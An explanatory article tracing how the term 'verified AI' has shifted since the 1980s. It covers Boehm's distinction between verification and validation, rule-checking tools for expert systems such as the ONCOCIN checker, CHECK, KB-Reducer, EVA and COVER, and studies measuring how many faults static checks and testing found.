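# Verified AI: how the meaning of the term has changed since the 1980s

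## Verification, validation and expert systems: the basic terms

"Verified AI" is a label for artificial intelligence systems that someone has checked and found correct in some sense. The word "verification" came into AI from software engineering in the 1980s, when many of the AI programs that companies used were collections of if-then rules. Engineers have since applied it to very different checks on very different systems. In 2016 the computer scientists Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry defined "Verified AI" in terms of mathematical requirements, while United States agencies tend to treat verification as one part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The older, looser uses are also still current.

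People can call the same program "verified" after checking different things. For example, a freight company might own a program that decides where to put each crate in a lorry, based on the crate's weight, contents and destination. A software engineer calls the program verified after a tool finds no contradictions between its rules. A tester calls it verified after running it on 500 past loads and having an experienced loader accept the plans. A mathematician calls it verified after proving that it can never stack a crate of more than 200 kg on top of another. Each may be right about what they checked, but rules that never contradict each other can still produce bad plans, 500 good plans do not guarantee that the next will be good, and the proof about heavy crates does not show that fragile ones are safe.

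### Specification, verification and validation

A check needs something to check against. Engineers usually write this down as a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do. For the lorry it might have three lines:

- a crate of more than 200 kg travels on the floor;
- nothing stands on a crate of fragile goods;
- when the lorry leaves the depot, the loads on its left and right sides differ by no more than 300 kg.

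In plain English, the second line is ambiguous because people can disagree about what is fragile. A formal specification removes this ambiguity by stating requirements in mathematics or logic. For example, if L and R are the total weights on the two sides at departure, the third line becomes |L − R| ≤ 300, and anyone with the plan and the weights can check whether it holds.

A specification can itself be wrong. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, describe it as a statement about one proposed solution to a problem. That solution may not achieve its goal, and the people who write specifications make mistakes. Software engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks whether a program conforms to its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. The best-known way of telling them apart comes from Barry Boehm, an engineer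 at the American company TRW, whose *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) reduced the distinction to two questions. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Most later writers say "system" instead of "product".

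The lorry example shows how a program can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the program puts all the crates for the first two stops on the left and all the crates for later stops on the right, with 1,200 kg on each side. At the depot the difference is zero, and the plan satisfies every line of the specification. After the second stop the left side is empty and the right side still holds 1,200 kg. The difference is now four times the permitted limit, and the lorry may tip over on a bend. More checking against the same three lines would never expose the fault, because they limit the difference only "when the lorry leaves the depot".

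In Pezzè and Young's vocabulary, this program is dependable (consistent with its specification) but not useful (it doesn't meet its actual goals). They add that verification always compares two descriptions, such as a design with a list of requirements, or program code with the design. Validation compares a description, or the running system, with what people actually need, so it involves human judgement and disagreement.

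The specification was often the weak point of rule-based AI programs from the start. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece also uses the example of vehicle loading, and separates minimum requirements from desired ones. A minimum requirement is that the program never produces a load so unbalanced that it endangers the operators. A desired requirement might be that at least 90% of its loads come within 15% of the optimum. Engineers can state the safety requirement fairly precisely, but the desired one is much harder to state because nobody may know the optimal load. Preece points out that people turned to such programs specifically for ill-defined problems, which lead to ill-defined requirements.

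Boehm's distinction is the conventional view, as Preece says, but not every engineering document follows it. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, software validation means confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. Under Boehm's distinction, that would be verification. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on the standard's definitions, notes that they leave engineers without a term for software that fulfils its specification but then acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification did not cover, as happened with the lorry. A National Academies committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in 1993 had communication problems over such terms, and new terminology from NASA made them worse.

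### The definition of 1982

Two years before Boehm's article, a survey by three computer scientists at the National Science Foundation and the National Bureau of Standards had given a different definition. In *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982) defined verification as the demonstration of the software's consistency, completeness and correctness at each stage of development and between stages. The stages run from requirements through design and construction to maintenance. The three spread this work across the stages because an error costs more to correct the later in development someone finds it.

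The survey defines validation as determining whether the final program is correct with respect to the users' needs and requirements, and says developers usually achieve this by verifying each stage. This is optimistic, because if the requirements omit what happens after the second delivery, the finished program will omit it too, even if the design and code follow the requirements faithfully. The survey partly guards against this by asking developers to check that the requirements are adequate and to write scenarios of expected use. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to discover.

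Expert-system researchers adopted both formulas. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, quote the 1982 definition, without its reference to stages, and in the same sentence gloss verification as "building the system right". The two differ slightly, because building a system right requires a statement of what counts as right, whereas an engineer can establish that a set of rules is consistent by looking at the rules alone. Pezzè and Young allow for both. They hold that one can judge a program correct only against a specification but can judge some programs incorrect because they are ill-formed, and they count such checks as verification. The engineer in the freight company who found no contradictions had verified the program in this limited sense. Expert-system researchers came to disagree about whether such a check should be called verification at all.

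### Rule base and inference engine

An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying recorded expert knowledge. Such systems came out of research in the 1960s and 1970s and spread through business in the 1980s. O'Keefe and O'Leary's examples include R1/XCON, which configured VAX computers for the manufacturer Digital; ONCOCIN, which helped doctors choose chemotherapy treatments; and ExperTAX, which the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand used to give advice on corporate tax planning.

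The typical system has two parts. The rule base is the set of if-then rules in which developers have recorded what the experts know. The inference engine is a general-purpose program that applies those rules to the facts of a case. In the lorry program the rule base might contain these:

- Rule 1: IF a crate weighs more than 200 kg, THEN it is heavy.
- Rule 2: IF a crate is heavy, THEN it travels on the floor.
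- Rule 3: IF a crate travels on the floor and contains glass, THEN nothing stands on it.

The clerk enters a crate of glass that weighs 250 kg. The engine compares these facts with the conditions of the rules. Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds the fact that the crate is heavy. Rule 2 now applies, and the engine adds that the crate travels on the floor. This fact and the glass satisfy the two conditions of Rule 3, so the engine concludes that nothing may stand on the crate. Engineers call this forward chaining. An engine can also work backwards, starting with the question of whether anything may stand on the crate and looking for the facts that would answer it. Either way, a person can check afterwards which rule led to which conclusion.

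Developers often bought the inference engine as part of a package called a shell and supplied only the rules. They tended to assume that the shell's maker had verified the engine, although O'Keefe and O'Leary note that specifications of what an engine does were rare. So most of the verification effort went into the rule base.

O'Keefe and O'Leary argue that an expert system is both software and a model of somebody's knowledge, and that no model is perfect. A developer can therefore verify the software completely and still have a wrong model. For example, the engine may apply all three rules correctly even though the 200 kg threshold is bad advice.

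### Static checks, tests and proofs

The engineer, tester and mathematician at the freight company each used a different method, and small changes to the rules show what each method can find.

Suppose a second expert adds a Rule 4: IF a crate is heavy, THEN it travels on the top layer. A static check, which examines the text or structure of a program without running it, finds the fault because Rules 2 and 4 have the same condition and incompatible conclusions. Tests might miss it if the engine happens to stop at Rule 2 whenever both apply. Suppose instead that there is no Rule 4, but someone has mistyped Rule 1 so that a crate counts as heavy only above 2,000 kg. The rules are still consistent with one another, so the static check finds nothing, but a single test with a 250 kg crate could reveal the mistake. Static checks are also weak at finding missing knowledge. In the original rule base,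 a 20 kg crate of glass triggers none of the three rules and so gets no protection, but a tool without the information that glass breaks has no particular basis for flagging this. O'Keefe and O'Leary concede that completeness checks can find some likely gaps in the structure of the rules but cannot establish that the knowledge is complete.

Testing means running the program on sample inputs and comparing its output with the expected output. Adrion and colleagues note that a description of the expected behaviour is frequently the hardest of a test's requirements to obtain. The difficulty is worse for expert systems. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a page of written tax advice, which only someone with considerable expertise can compare with another adviser's plan.

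Testing also usually covers only a sample of the possible inputs. Trying every one would be as good as a proof, but this is hardly ever possible. Pezzè and Young give the example of a program that only adds two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each. It has 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 585 years. Adrion and colleagues report that no algorithm exists for choosing a smaller set of tests whose success would guarantee correctness. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* recalls that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already said at a NATO conference in Rome in 1969 that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

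A proof covers all the inputs in its scope. In the scheme that Adrion and colleagues describe, the prover states an input assertion, which is assumed true when the program starts, and an output assertion, which must be true when it ends, and then shows that the program always leads from the first to the second. For the lorry, the input assertion is that a crate weighs more than 200 kg, and the output assertion is that it travels on the floor. Any such crate is heavy by Rule 1 and therefore travels on the floor by Rule 2. This argument relies only on the crate weighing more than 200 kg, so it holds for 201 kg and for 20,000. The prover must also show that the program stops, which is easy here because no rule leads back to an earlier one. With the mistyped Rule 1, the proof would fail at its first step, and any crate between 200 and 2,000 kg would be a counterexample.

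Even this small proof assumes that the engine applies every rule whose conditions hold and that no other rule moves the crate. It also establishes only the property somebody thought to write down, and the lorry with all its early deliveries on the left satisfies that property.

Proofs of larger programs are much harder. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, and Pezzè and Young explain that the same limit applies to almost every interesting property of a program's behaviour. Any general method must therefore fail on some programs, but an engineer can choose which kind of error it makes. Pezzè and Young call testing optimistic because it may accept a program that has a fault, and they call many automatic analyses pessimistic because they may reject a program that has none. Adrion and colleagues reported in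 1982 that people disagreed about whether automated proof would ever be of much practical use. Proof remained rare for rule-based systems, and Preece found few documented cases in which anyone had used it to verify what users required.

### Neural networks

A neural network, the kind of program behind most present-day AI, contains no rules of this sort. It consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Developers start with arbitrary weights and let a training procedure adjust them, over many examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. A network for loading lorries might learn from thousands of past plans, and it might well put heavy crates on the floor because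 the loaders did. But nobody wrote "more than 200 kg" into it. Whatever corresponds to that threshold is spread over many weights and may not be sharp.

In a neural network, a tool that looks for contradictory rules has no rules to compare, and an expert who could read Rule 1 and say that 200 should be 150 cannot interpret a table of weights. Tests work as before because they need only inputs and outputs. Proof remains possible in principle because a network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, but the two-step argument about heavy crates no longer applies. The prover must instead reason about the arithmetic of every unit that could affect the result. The prover also needs a formal specification, which is easy enough to write for crates and kilograms. To write one for a network that must recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, someone would first have to define a pedestrian in terms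 of the brightness of individual pixels.

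## Checking rule bases for logical faults

The contradiction between two of the lorry program's four rules is easy to see, but people can't reliably find contradictions by eye among hundreds of rules. From the early 1980s, researchers wrote programs to find them. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that the first is generally believed to be a rule checker that a Stanford University group produced in 1982 for ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser.

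Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wanted a way to check an expert system's rules before the system could run. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, they explain that the builders of a new system may be unable to run even simple test cases until they have encoded the entire rule base. A static check doesn't require a finished program or patient records.

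In this line of work, "verification" came to mean the limited kind of check that the freight company's engineer made. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) uses the word for checking a rule base for anomalies, which are logical patterns that often indicate a fault. A contradiction between two rules has the same form whether the rules are about tumours or lorries, so one tool can check both kinds of rule base.

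### How the ONCOCIN rule checker worked

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients who were receiving experimental treatments. Each of its rules concluded a value for one quantity, such as the dose of a drug, and each had a context, meaning the drug or combination of drugs to which it applied. The checker went through the rules in three steps:

1. It put all the rules that conclude a value for the same quantity in the same context into one group.
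2. It collected every condition that the rules in a group mention and made a table of all the possible combinations of their values, showing which rules apply to each combination and what they conclude.
3. It reported a conflict where rules reached different conclusions for the same combination, a redundancy where they reached the same one, and a missing rule where no rule applied.

For example, suppose a much simpler adviser considers only whether the patient has a fever and whether the blood count is low, normal or high. It has four rules:

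- R1: IF fever and low count, THEN reduce the dose.
- R2: IF fever, THEN reduce the dose.
- R3: IF high count, THEN give the full dose.
- R4: IF no fever and normal count, THEN give the full dose.

All four conclude a value for the dose, so they form one group. There are 2 × 3 = 6 combinations:

| Fever | Blood count | Rules that apply | Conclusion | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | low | R1, R2 | reduce | redundancy |
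| yes | normal | R2 | reduce | – |
| yes | high | R2, R3 | reduce and full | conflict |
| no | low | none | none | missing rule |
| no | normal | R4 | full | – |
| no | high | R3 | full | – |

R1 is redundant because R2 already reduces the dose for everyone with a fever. Suwa and colleagues call this kind of redundancy subsumption, in which two rules have the same conclusion but one has extra conditions. R2 and R3 give incompatible instructions for a patient with a fever and a high count, and no rule covers a patient with a low count and no fever. The table doesn't show how to repair these faults. The developers could remove the conflict by limiting R3 to patients without a fever or by limiting R2 to patients whose count is not high, but only someone who knows about chemotherapy can choose between them.

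Suwa and colleagues show a real table of rules for dosing cytoxan, a drug in the CVP combination. A developer had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had caused errors. The rules depended on three conditions: whether the blood counts were good enough to avoid a dose reduction, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. Of the eight combinations, one had two redundant rules and two had no rule. Another had a conflict, for patients with poor blood counts in a later cycle of chemotherapy that was also their first since radiation. Rule 600 set their dose at 250 mg per square metre of body surface or the previous dose, whichever was smaller, while Rule 69 reduced this amount further because of the blood counts. For each combination without a rule, the checker could print the missing rule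 in English and leave the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

Some of the patterns in such a table are harmless. In the cytoxan table, Rule 76 often gave a different result from other rules, but the checker did not count this as a conflict because Rule 76 was a default that ONCOCIN used only if every normal rule failed. Redundant rules did no harm in ONCOCIN either, since it stopped at the first rule that succeeded, but they could cause errors later if someone corrected one and forgot the other. In a program that adds up evidence for a diagnosis, a redundant rule is worse because it counts the same evidence twice. Some gaps don't need a rule, because a table that lists all combinations of sex and pregnancy will include impossible ones, such as a pregnant man. The checker therefore displayed possible errors and left the expert to decide which were real.

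In a later book chapter, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe report that in practice the checker suggested rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found arose because somebody had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions. When the developers discussed it with the specialist, they realised that several yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single quantity. This evidence comes from the people who built the checker and covers only one system, but it suggests that even a mistaken suggestion can be useful.

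### The four anomalies in logical notation

Other developers soon wrote their own checkers and used words such as "redundant" and "conflicting" in different senses. To compare the tools, Preece and colleagues defined four kinds of anomaly in logical terms.

They write a rule as L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ → M, where ∧ means "and", the Ls are the conditions and M is the conclusion. Let K be the rule base and let E be a set of inputs that can occur together, such as {fever, high count}. K ∪ E ⊢ M means that M follows logically from the rules and the inputs. Experts also declare some sets impermissible, such as {male, pregnant} or, here, {reduce, full}. Finally, let Out(K, E) be the set of final conclusions that follow from K and E. In slightly simplified form, the definitions are:

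- **Redundancy.** A rule r is redundant if Out(K, E) = Out(K − {r}, E) for every permissible E. Deleting the rule would never change the program's advice.
- **Conflict**, which Preece and colleagues call ambivalence. For some permissible E there is an impermissible set {M₁, …, Mₖ} such that K ∪ E ⊢ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₖ. Some possible patient would get incompatible advice.
- **Circularity.** There are rules r₁, …, rₙ such that the conclusion of each is a condition of the next, and the conclusion of rₙ is a condition of r₁. A program that applies them might go round for ever.
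- **Deficiency.** For some permissible E, Out(K, E) = ∅. Some possible patient would get no advice.

In the dose example, deleting R1 does not change the conclusions in any of the six cases. Both "reduce" and "full" follow when E = {fever, high count}, and no conclusion follows when E = {no fever, low count}. There is no circularity because no rule has the dose as a condition.

Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* gives a real example of circularity from DISPLAN, a program that the British health service used to plan patients' care. To find out whether an occupational therapist was supporting a patient's mobility, DISPLAN had to find out whether mobility needed extra support. This depended on whether any service, including the occupational therapist, was already supporting it. Other loops are deliberate, and many inference engines can detect when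 they are entering one.

The definition of deficiency covers only cases in which the program reaches no conclusion at all. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* has a stronger definition, under which a rule base is deficient if it fails to reach a conclusion that it should reach. This is closer to what a doctor would want to know, but no tool can apply it by examining the rules alone, since the rules don't specify which conclusions the program should reach.

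### Exchanging the two doses

Now exchange "reduce" and "full" in all four rules:

- R1: IF fever and low count, THEN give the full dose.
- R2: IF fever, THEN give the full dose.
- R3: IF high count, THEN reduce the dose.
- R4: IF no fever and normal count, THEN reduce the dose.

The table is unchanged: R1 is redundant, with a conflict at fever and high count and a gap at no fever and low count. It must be, because the definitions depend only on which conclusions follow from which inputs and which conclusions are incompatible, and "reduce" and "full" are still incompatible when swapped.

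Developers could repair both versions and still have the problem. In the original, they might delete R1, limit R3 to patients without a fever, and add a rule that reduces the dose for patients with a low count and no fever. Each of the six cases then has exactly one rule and one conclusion. If they make the same repairs to the exchanged version, with the doses the other way round, both rule bases pass every check but give opposite advice for every patient.

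Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such programs. They inspect the form of the rules and have no access to knowledge about the real world, so someone who understands the treatment has to compare the advice with what patients need.

### CHECK and comparisons between pairs of rules

The next well-known tool was CHECK, which engineers at the American aerospace company Lockheed wrote for their own expert-system shell. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) lists several faults that CHECK found and the ONCOCIN checker did not look for: circular chains of rules, conditions that nothing could satisfy, and conclusions that nothing used. Spelling mistakes often produce such faults. For example, if one rule concludes that somebody is a "profesor" and every other rule tests for "professor", no other rule uses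 the misspelt conclusion. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes a later version that also looked for unnecessary conditions and for values that a quantity was not allowed to take.

CHECK did most of this by comparing rules two at a time and recording the results in three tables. One recorded whether the two rules' conditions were the same, different or in conflict, or whether one set contained the other. Another did the same for their conclusions. The third recorded whether one rule's conclusion was a condition of the other, and CHECK used it to trace how the rules fed into each other and search for loops. For R1 and R2, the tables would show that the conclusions are identical and that R1 has all of R2's conditions plus one more, so CHECK would report R1 as subsumed. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which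 is 6 for four rules and 4,950 for a hundred.

CHECK could miss conflicts that a table of all combinations would show. According to Preece and colleagues, it reported a conflict only if the two rules had logically identical conditions, so it would have missed the one between R2, which depends on fever, and R3, which depends on a high count. They interpret the ONCOCIN program as almost as limited, finding conflicts only where one rule's conditions include the other's. But the procedure that Suwa and colleagues published goes through the combinations one by one and would find this conflict.

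It is hard to tell how useful CHECK was. Its developers wrote that they had used it to analyse "a wide variety of knowledge bases", but Preece and colleagues point out that the papers on CHECK give no examples of its use on real ones.

### Contradictions that need a chain of rules

Suppose the clinic adds two rules to the original four:

- R5: IF fever, THEN suspect an infection.
- R6: IF an infection is suspected, THEN give no treatment today.

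For a patient with a fever, R2 calls for a reduced dose today. But R5 concludes from the fever that an infection is suspected, and R6 then calls for no treatment. The ONCOCIN checker would miss this contradiction because R2 concludes a dose and R6 concludes whether to treat, so they belong to different tables. CHECK would compare R2 with R6, but even if it were given the information that their conclusions conflict, it would not match the condition "fever" with the condition "infection is suspected", because R5 connects the two and is not part of the comparison.

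Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, thought that such cases were almost certainly much more common, and more troublesome, than pairs of rules that contradict each other directly. A rule can also be redundant because a chain of other rules implies it. One DISPLAN rule said that lucid patients had no problem with their mental state. Two others together implied the same thing. The first said that an assessment of mental state was irrelevant if the patient was lucid, and the second said that if any assessment was irrelevant, there was no problem in that area. Preece and Shinghal attribute this redundancy to maintenance in which somebody introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments without revising all the older rules.

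To find such faults a tool has to follow the rules back to the inputs. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, did this for the whole rule base at once. It started with the rules whose conditions are all inputs, then took the rules that depend on those, and so on upwards. For each conclusion it built up a label, which lists the smallest sets of inputs that lead to that conclusion. In the example it would work as follows:

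1. R2 gives "reduced dose" the label {fever}. R1 would add {fever, low count}, but KB-Reducer drops this because {fever} is already enough.
2. R5 gives "infection suspected" the label {fever}.
3. R6 depends on "infection suspected", so "no treatment today" inherits the label {fever}.
4. The developers have declared "reduced dose" and "no treatment today" incompatible. KB-Reducer compares their labels, finds that the same input leads to both, and reports a contradiction.

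The same method finds the conflict between R2 and R3 that CHECK misses. The label of "reduced dose" is {fever} and one set in the label of "full dose" is {high count}. KB-Reducer combines them into {fever, high count} and reports a potential contradiction unless somebody has declared that no patient can have both.

Lockheed's second tool, the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA), worked in the opposite direction. *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems* (Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues) describes a system built around a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. For each set of conclusions that the developers had declared incompatible, EVA tried to prove all of them together. Proving "reduced dose" requires a fever (R2). Proving "no treatment today" requires a suspected infection (R6), which also requires a fever (R5). Fever is an input, so EVA assumes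 that the user has supplied it. The proof succeeds, and the list of assumptions, here just {fever}, describes the patients who would get contradictory advice.

EVA could test for redundancy in a similar way. To test R1, it would remove the rule, assume a fever and a low count, and try to prove "reduce the dose" from the remaining rules. R2 provides the proof, so R1 is redundant.

If EVA found a set of facts that led to a contradiction, it was meant to prompt the developer to say whether they could ever occur together. Stachowitz and colleagues give the example of a rule that big new things are expensive and a rule that big broken things are not. The rules contradict each other only for something that is new, big and broken. If the developer answers that no such thing exists, EVA records this as a constraint and stops reporting the contradiction. Developers could also state that two words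 mean the same thing or that every submarine is a ship, which allowed EVA to find conflicts between rules that were worded differently. The checks thus began to use knowledge about the world, but only what somebody had written down.

One planned part of EVA, the "rule refiner", might even have exposed the exchanged doses. It would apply a rule to particular cases and ask the expert whether the results were right. In the paper's example, the rule is that every man can be president of the United States. The refiner asks about Sam, who is 22, and Ray, who was born in France, and the expert's answers show that the rule is too general. An expert would presumably also have objected to a full dose for a patient with a fever and a low blood count. But like testing, this method relies on human judgement about sample cases, not on the logic of the rules.

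EVA fulfilled these ambitions only in part. When Stachowitz and colleagues described it, they had prototypes of three of the checkers and parts of another, and were still designing the rest. Preece and colleagues later complained that publications on EVA did not always distinguish finished work from plans and gave only toy examples. Preece judged that EVA had achieved its goals to a limited extent, since its prototype could check rule bases written in several popular expert-system languages. By then, though, Lockheed had stopped developing EVA and nobody was using it.

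### COVER and the cost of checking

Following chains takes far more computing than comparing pairs. In the worst case, KB-Reducer has to check every combination of inputs being true, false or absent, which makes 3ⁿ combinations for n inputs, or about 8.5 × 10¹¹ for only 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely happen because nobody writes enough rules to distinguish so many cases. In practice, KB-Reducer took 10 hours of processor time on a 1980s workstation to check 570 rules, and generated 35,000 combinations of inputs. Preece adds that engineers at Boeing ran a later version on seven of their own systems and never met the worst case, but still found that the tool needed a great deal of computing.

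COVER (short for "comprehensive verifier") dealt with the cost by letting users choose how deep to go. Preece wrote the first version in Britain and developed it further with Shinghal and others at Concordia University in Montreal, with money from the telephone company Bell Canada. It had three levels of checking:

| Level | Examples of what it finds | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity check | conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses | in proportion to the number of rules |
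| Rule check | duplicate, subsumed or conflicting pairs of rules | with the square of the number of rules |
| Chain check | redundancies, conflicts and gaps that involve several rules | exponential in the worst case |

Preece and colleagues suggest running the integrity check, which might take a few minutes, whenever a developer has added a few rules. The chain check often took several hours, so they would keep it for major changes. Running the rule check first also makes the chain check's results easier to read, because the developer can remove a fault before the chain check reports it several times. For example, if two rules contradict each other and either of two earlier rules can trigger each of them, the chain check reports four contradictory combinations for a single fault.

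The amount of computation needed to follow chains of rules depends more on the length of the chains than on the number of rules. Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths as bᵈ, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of three rules give 27 paths and chains of ten give 59,049. In the five real systems they checked, most chains were short and the computation never approached the worst case. They thought this might be typical of expert systems, though they admitted five were too few to be sure.

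Gaps are the hardest anomaly to search for because a table of all combinations grows so quickly. One rule base had 144 rules and 49 quantities with three possible values each, so a full table would need 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³. COVER checked it by generating only about 11,000 combinations, mainly because it combined only quantities that the rules already connected and tried small combinations before large ones. If it found that no rule covered a patient with, say, a low count and no fever, it reported the gap once and skipped every larger combination that included those two facts. A full table would list the same gap again for every combination of values of the other 47 quantities.

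These shortcuts can cause COVER to miss gaps in the rules. If a treatment depends on both age and kidney function but the developers never connected the two in any rule, COVER may not detect that a rule for elderly patients with poor kidney function is missing. It also reported gaps that were not faults. In a Bell Canada program for diagnosing telephone equipment, COVER reported a missing rule for a case in which the fuse had not blown but the engineer had replaced it anyway. The program did not need that rule, because nobody who followed its questions would replace a working fuse.

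Even this reduced search could take too long for very complex rule bases. Users could then limit the size of the combinations that COVER tried, but a report of no gaps would apply only to combinations up to that size.

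## Experiments on how many faults the checks found

A list of anomalies shows a developer what a tool has found, but not how many faults it has missed. Few researchers tried to measure this. In the late 1990s Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, could find only five studies of how well any checks on expert systems worked. Three included some testing, and the other two covered only static checks and human inspection.

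### Seeded faults

To measure what share of faults a method finds, researchers must know how many faults there are. Nobody knows this for a real program, so researchers often insert faults into a working one. If they insert 20 and the method finds 5, its detection rate is 25%.

The detection rate depends on which faults researchers insert. Suppose a researcher puts ten faults into a larger version of the lorry program. Some are contradictions, like the rule that sent heavy crates to the top layer, and the others are wrong numbers, like 2,000 kg typed instead of 200. A static checker that finds every contradiction but no wrong numbers will detect 80% of the faults if eight are contradictions, but 20% if only two are. The rate indicates how well the checker would do on real projects only if the inserted faults resemble the mistakes developers make.

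Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai used this method at the University of Minnesota in 1992. According to Preece, their program had 41 rules about the manufacture of computer chips, and they seeded plausible faults at three phases of its development: specification, design and implementation. They then compared a simple static checker with several manual testing techniques, which Preece sorts into two kinds. In function-based testing, the tester chooses cases from the requirements and ignores how the program works inside. In structure-based testing, the tester chooses cases that exercise the program's parts, such as its rules. The methods found these percentages of the faults:

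| Phase of the seeded faults | Static checking | Structure-based testing | Function-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 38% | 54% | 75% |
| Design | 27% | 68% | 92% |
| Implementation | 19% | 74% | 62% |

The lorry program shows why the two kinds of testing can give different results. A single 250 kg crate of glass triggers all three of the program's original rules, so a structure-based tester might stop there. A function-based tester, starting from the requirement that nothing stands on fragile goods, might well also try a light crate of glass and find that no rule protects it. In the Minnesota experiment, function-based testing did better on faults from specification and design, and structure-based testing did better on faults from implementation.

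The static checker found the smallest share of faults from every phase and missed about four out of five implementation faults. Preece does not accept this as clear evidence against static checking. The checker was the most basic type, which only compares pairs of rules for conflict and redundancy, so it could not find gaps or contradictions that involve a chain of rules. The program was also small enough for testers to try every possible input. This is rarely possible with an industrial system, so testing may have done better here than it would elsewhere.

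Preece adds that the Minnesota researchers gave no data on which faults more than one method found. That data would help anyone deciding whether to use a static checker as well as tests. Function-based testing missed 8% of the design faults. Together, the two methods found every design fault if the checker's 27% included all of these, but only the 92% that testing found if the checker's 27% included none of them.

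### Real faults in a NASA program

Researchers can avoid having to choose realistic faults by looking for faults that a program already has. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, did this at the research institute SRI International. They studied a program for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly around outside a spacecraft. The backpack had two sets of electronics and thrusters, A and B, in case one failed. The program, which had 104 rules, compared the astronaut's command with the thrusters that the electronics had switched on. If they did not match, it tested the two sets in a backup mode and chose one that worked.

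Rushby and Crow list eleven problems. They found seven through static analysis, using a checking utility for the programming language, a text editor's search function and their own reading of the rules. Some of these were minor, such as inconsistent names and four facts that rules recorded but no rule used. Others could affect what the program did. One rule recorded the fact "checking thruster", but other rules looked for "checking thrusters". Four of the gyroscope rules required the automatic attitude control to be off, while all the similar rules required it to be on.

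Testing revealed three more problems. Rushby and Crow divided the possible inputs into eleven classes, such that the program should handle every input in a class in the same way, and used an automatic generator to produce thousands of cases. The program failed on four of the eleven classes:

- If the astronaut gave no command, it went into an endless loop.
- If it received several commands at once, it had no rules for checking them and could report that both sides were working when one was faulty.
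- In two classes where the side under suspicion worked in backup mode, it announced the wrong kind of failure before testing the other side, although it recovered correctly afterwards.

Rushby and Crow discovered the last problem by changing the order of the rules. Suppose side A is faulty in both its normal and its backup mode. With the rules in their original order, the program treated side A as suspect, tested it and found it bad. When they put the recovery rules before the testing rules, the program treated side A as suspect but never tested it, and reported it as sound. The program relied on the inference engine running earlier rules first when several could apply. The engine happened to do this, but the language's manual explicitly gave no guarantee about the order. Tests could not expose the problem while the rules stayed in an order that worked, but with a different version of the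 engine, the program might have failed completely without anyone changing a rule.

Since nobody knew how many faults the program contained, the study gives no detection rates, and Preece does not consider it reliable evidence of how effective the methods are. The program was also unusual for an expert system. Rushby and Crow concluded that it was not AI software in any meaningful sense because it carried out a fixed sequence of tests and actions. They rewrote most of it in about 100 lines of BASIC, a simple conventional language, whereas the original took nearly 1,500. Preece calls it a real application, but Rushby and Crow describe it as a demonstration prototype that nobody had tested exhaustively. It may have had more faults than a program in daily use.

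At Concordia University, Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on four programs, one of which appears to be the same NASA program. Of the other three, TAPES recommended products for a manufacturer of adhesive tape, DISPLAN was the British patient-care planner, and DMS1 diagnosed faults for Bell Canada. Preece gives the following numbers of anomalies. A dash means there is no figure, and size is the number of rules or equivalent objects.

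| | NASA backpack | TAPES | DISPLAN | DMS1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Conflict | – | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Circularity | – | – | 4 | – |
| Deficiency (gaps) | – | 16 | 17 | – |
| Size | 170 | 230 | 405 | 1,060 |

Preece reports that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in all four programs. DMS1, the largest program, had 17 anomalies among its 1,060 objects, while DISPLAN had 66 among 405. These are counts of anomalies, not faults, and nobody knows how many faults COVER missed. The study did not compare COVER with any other method.

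These results are compatible with the poor performance of static checking in Minnesota, although Preece thinks they contradict it. A tool that finds only a quarter of the faults in a program can still find serious ones in every program it checks.

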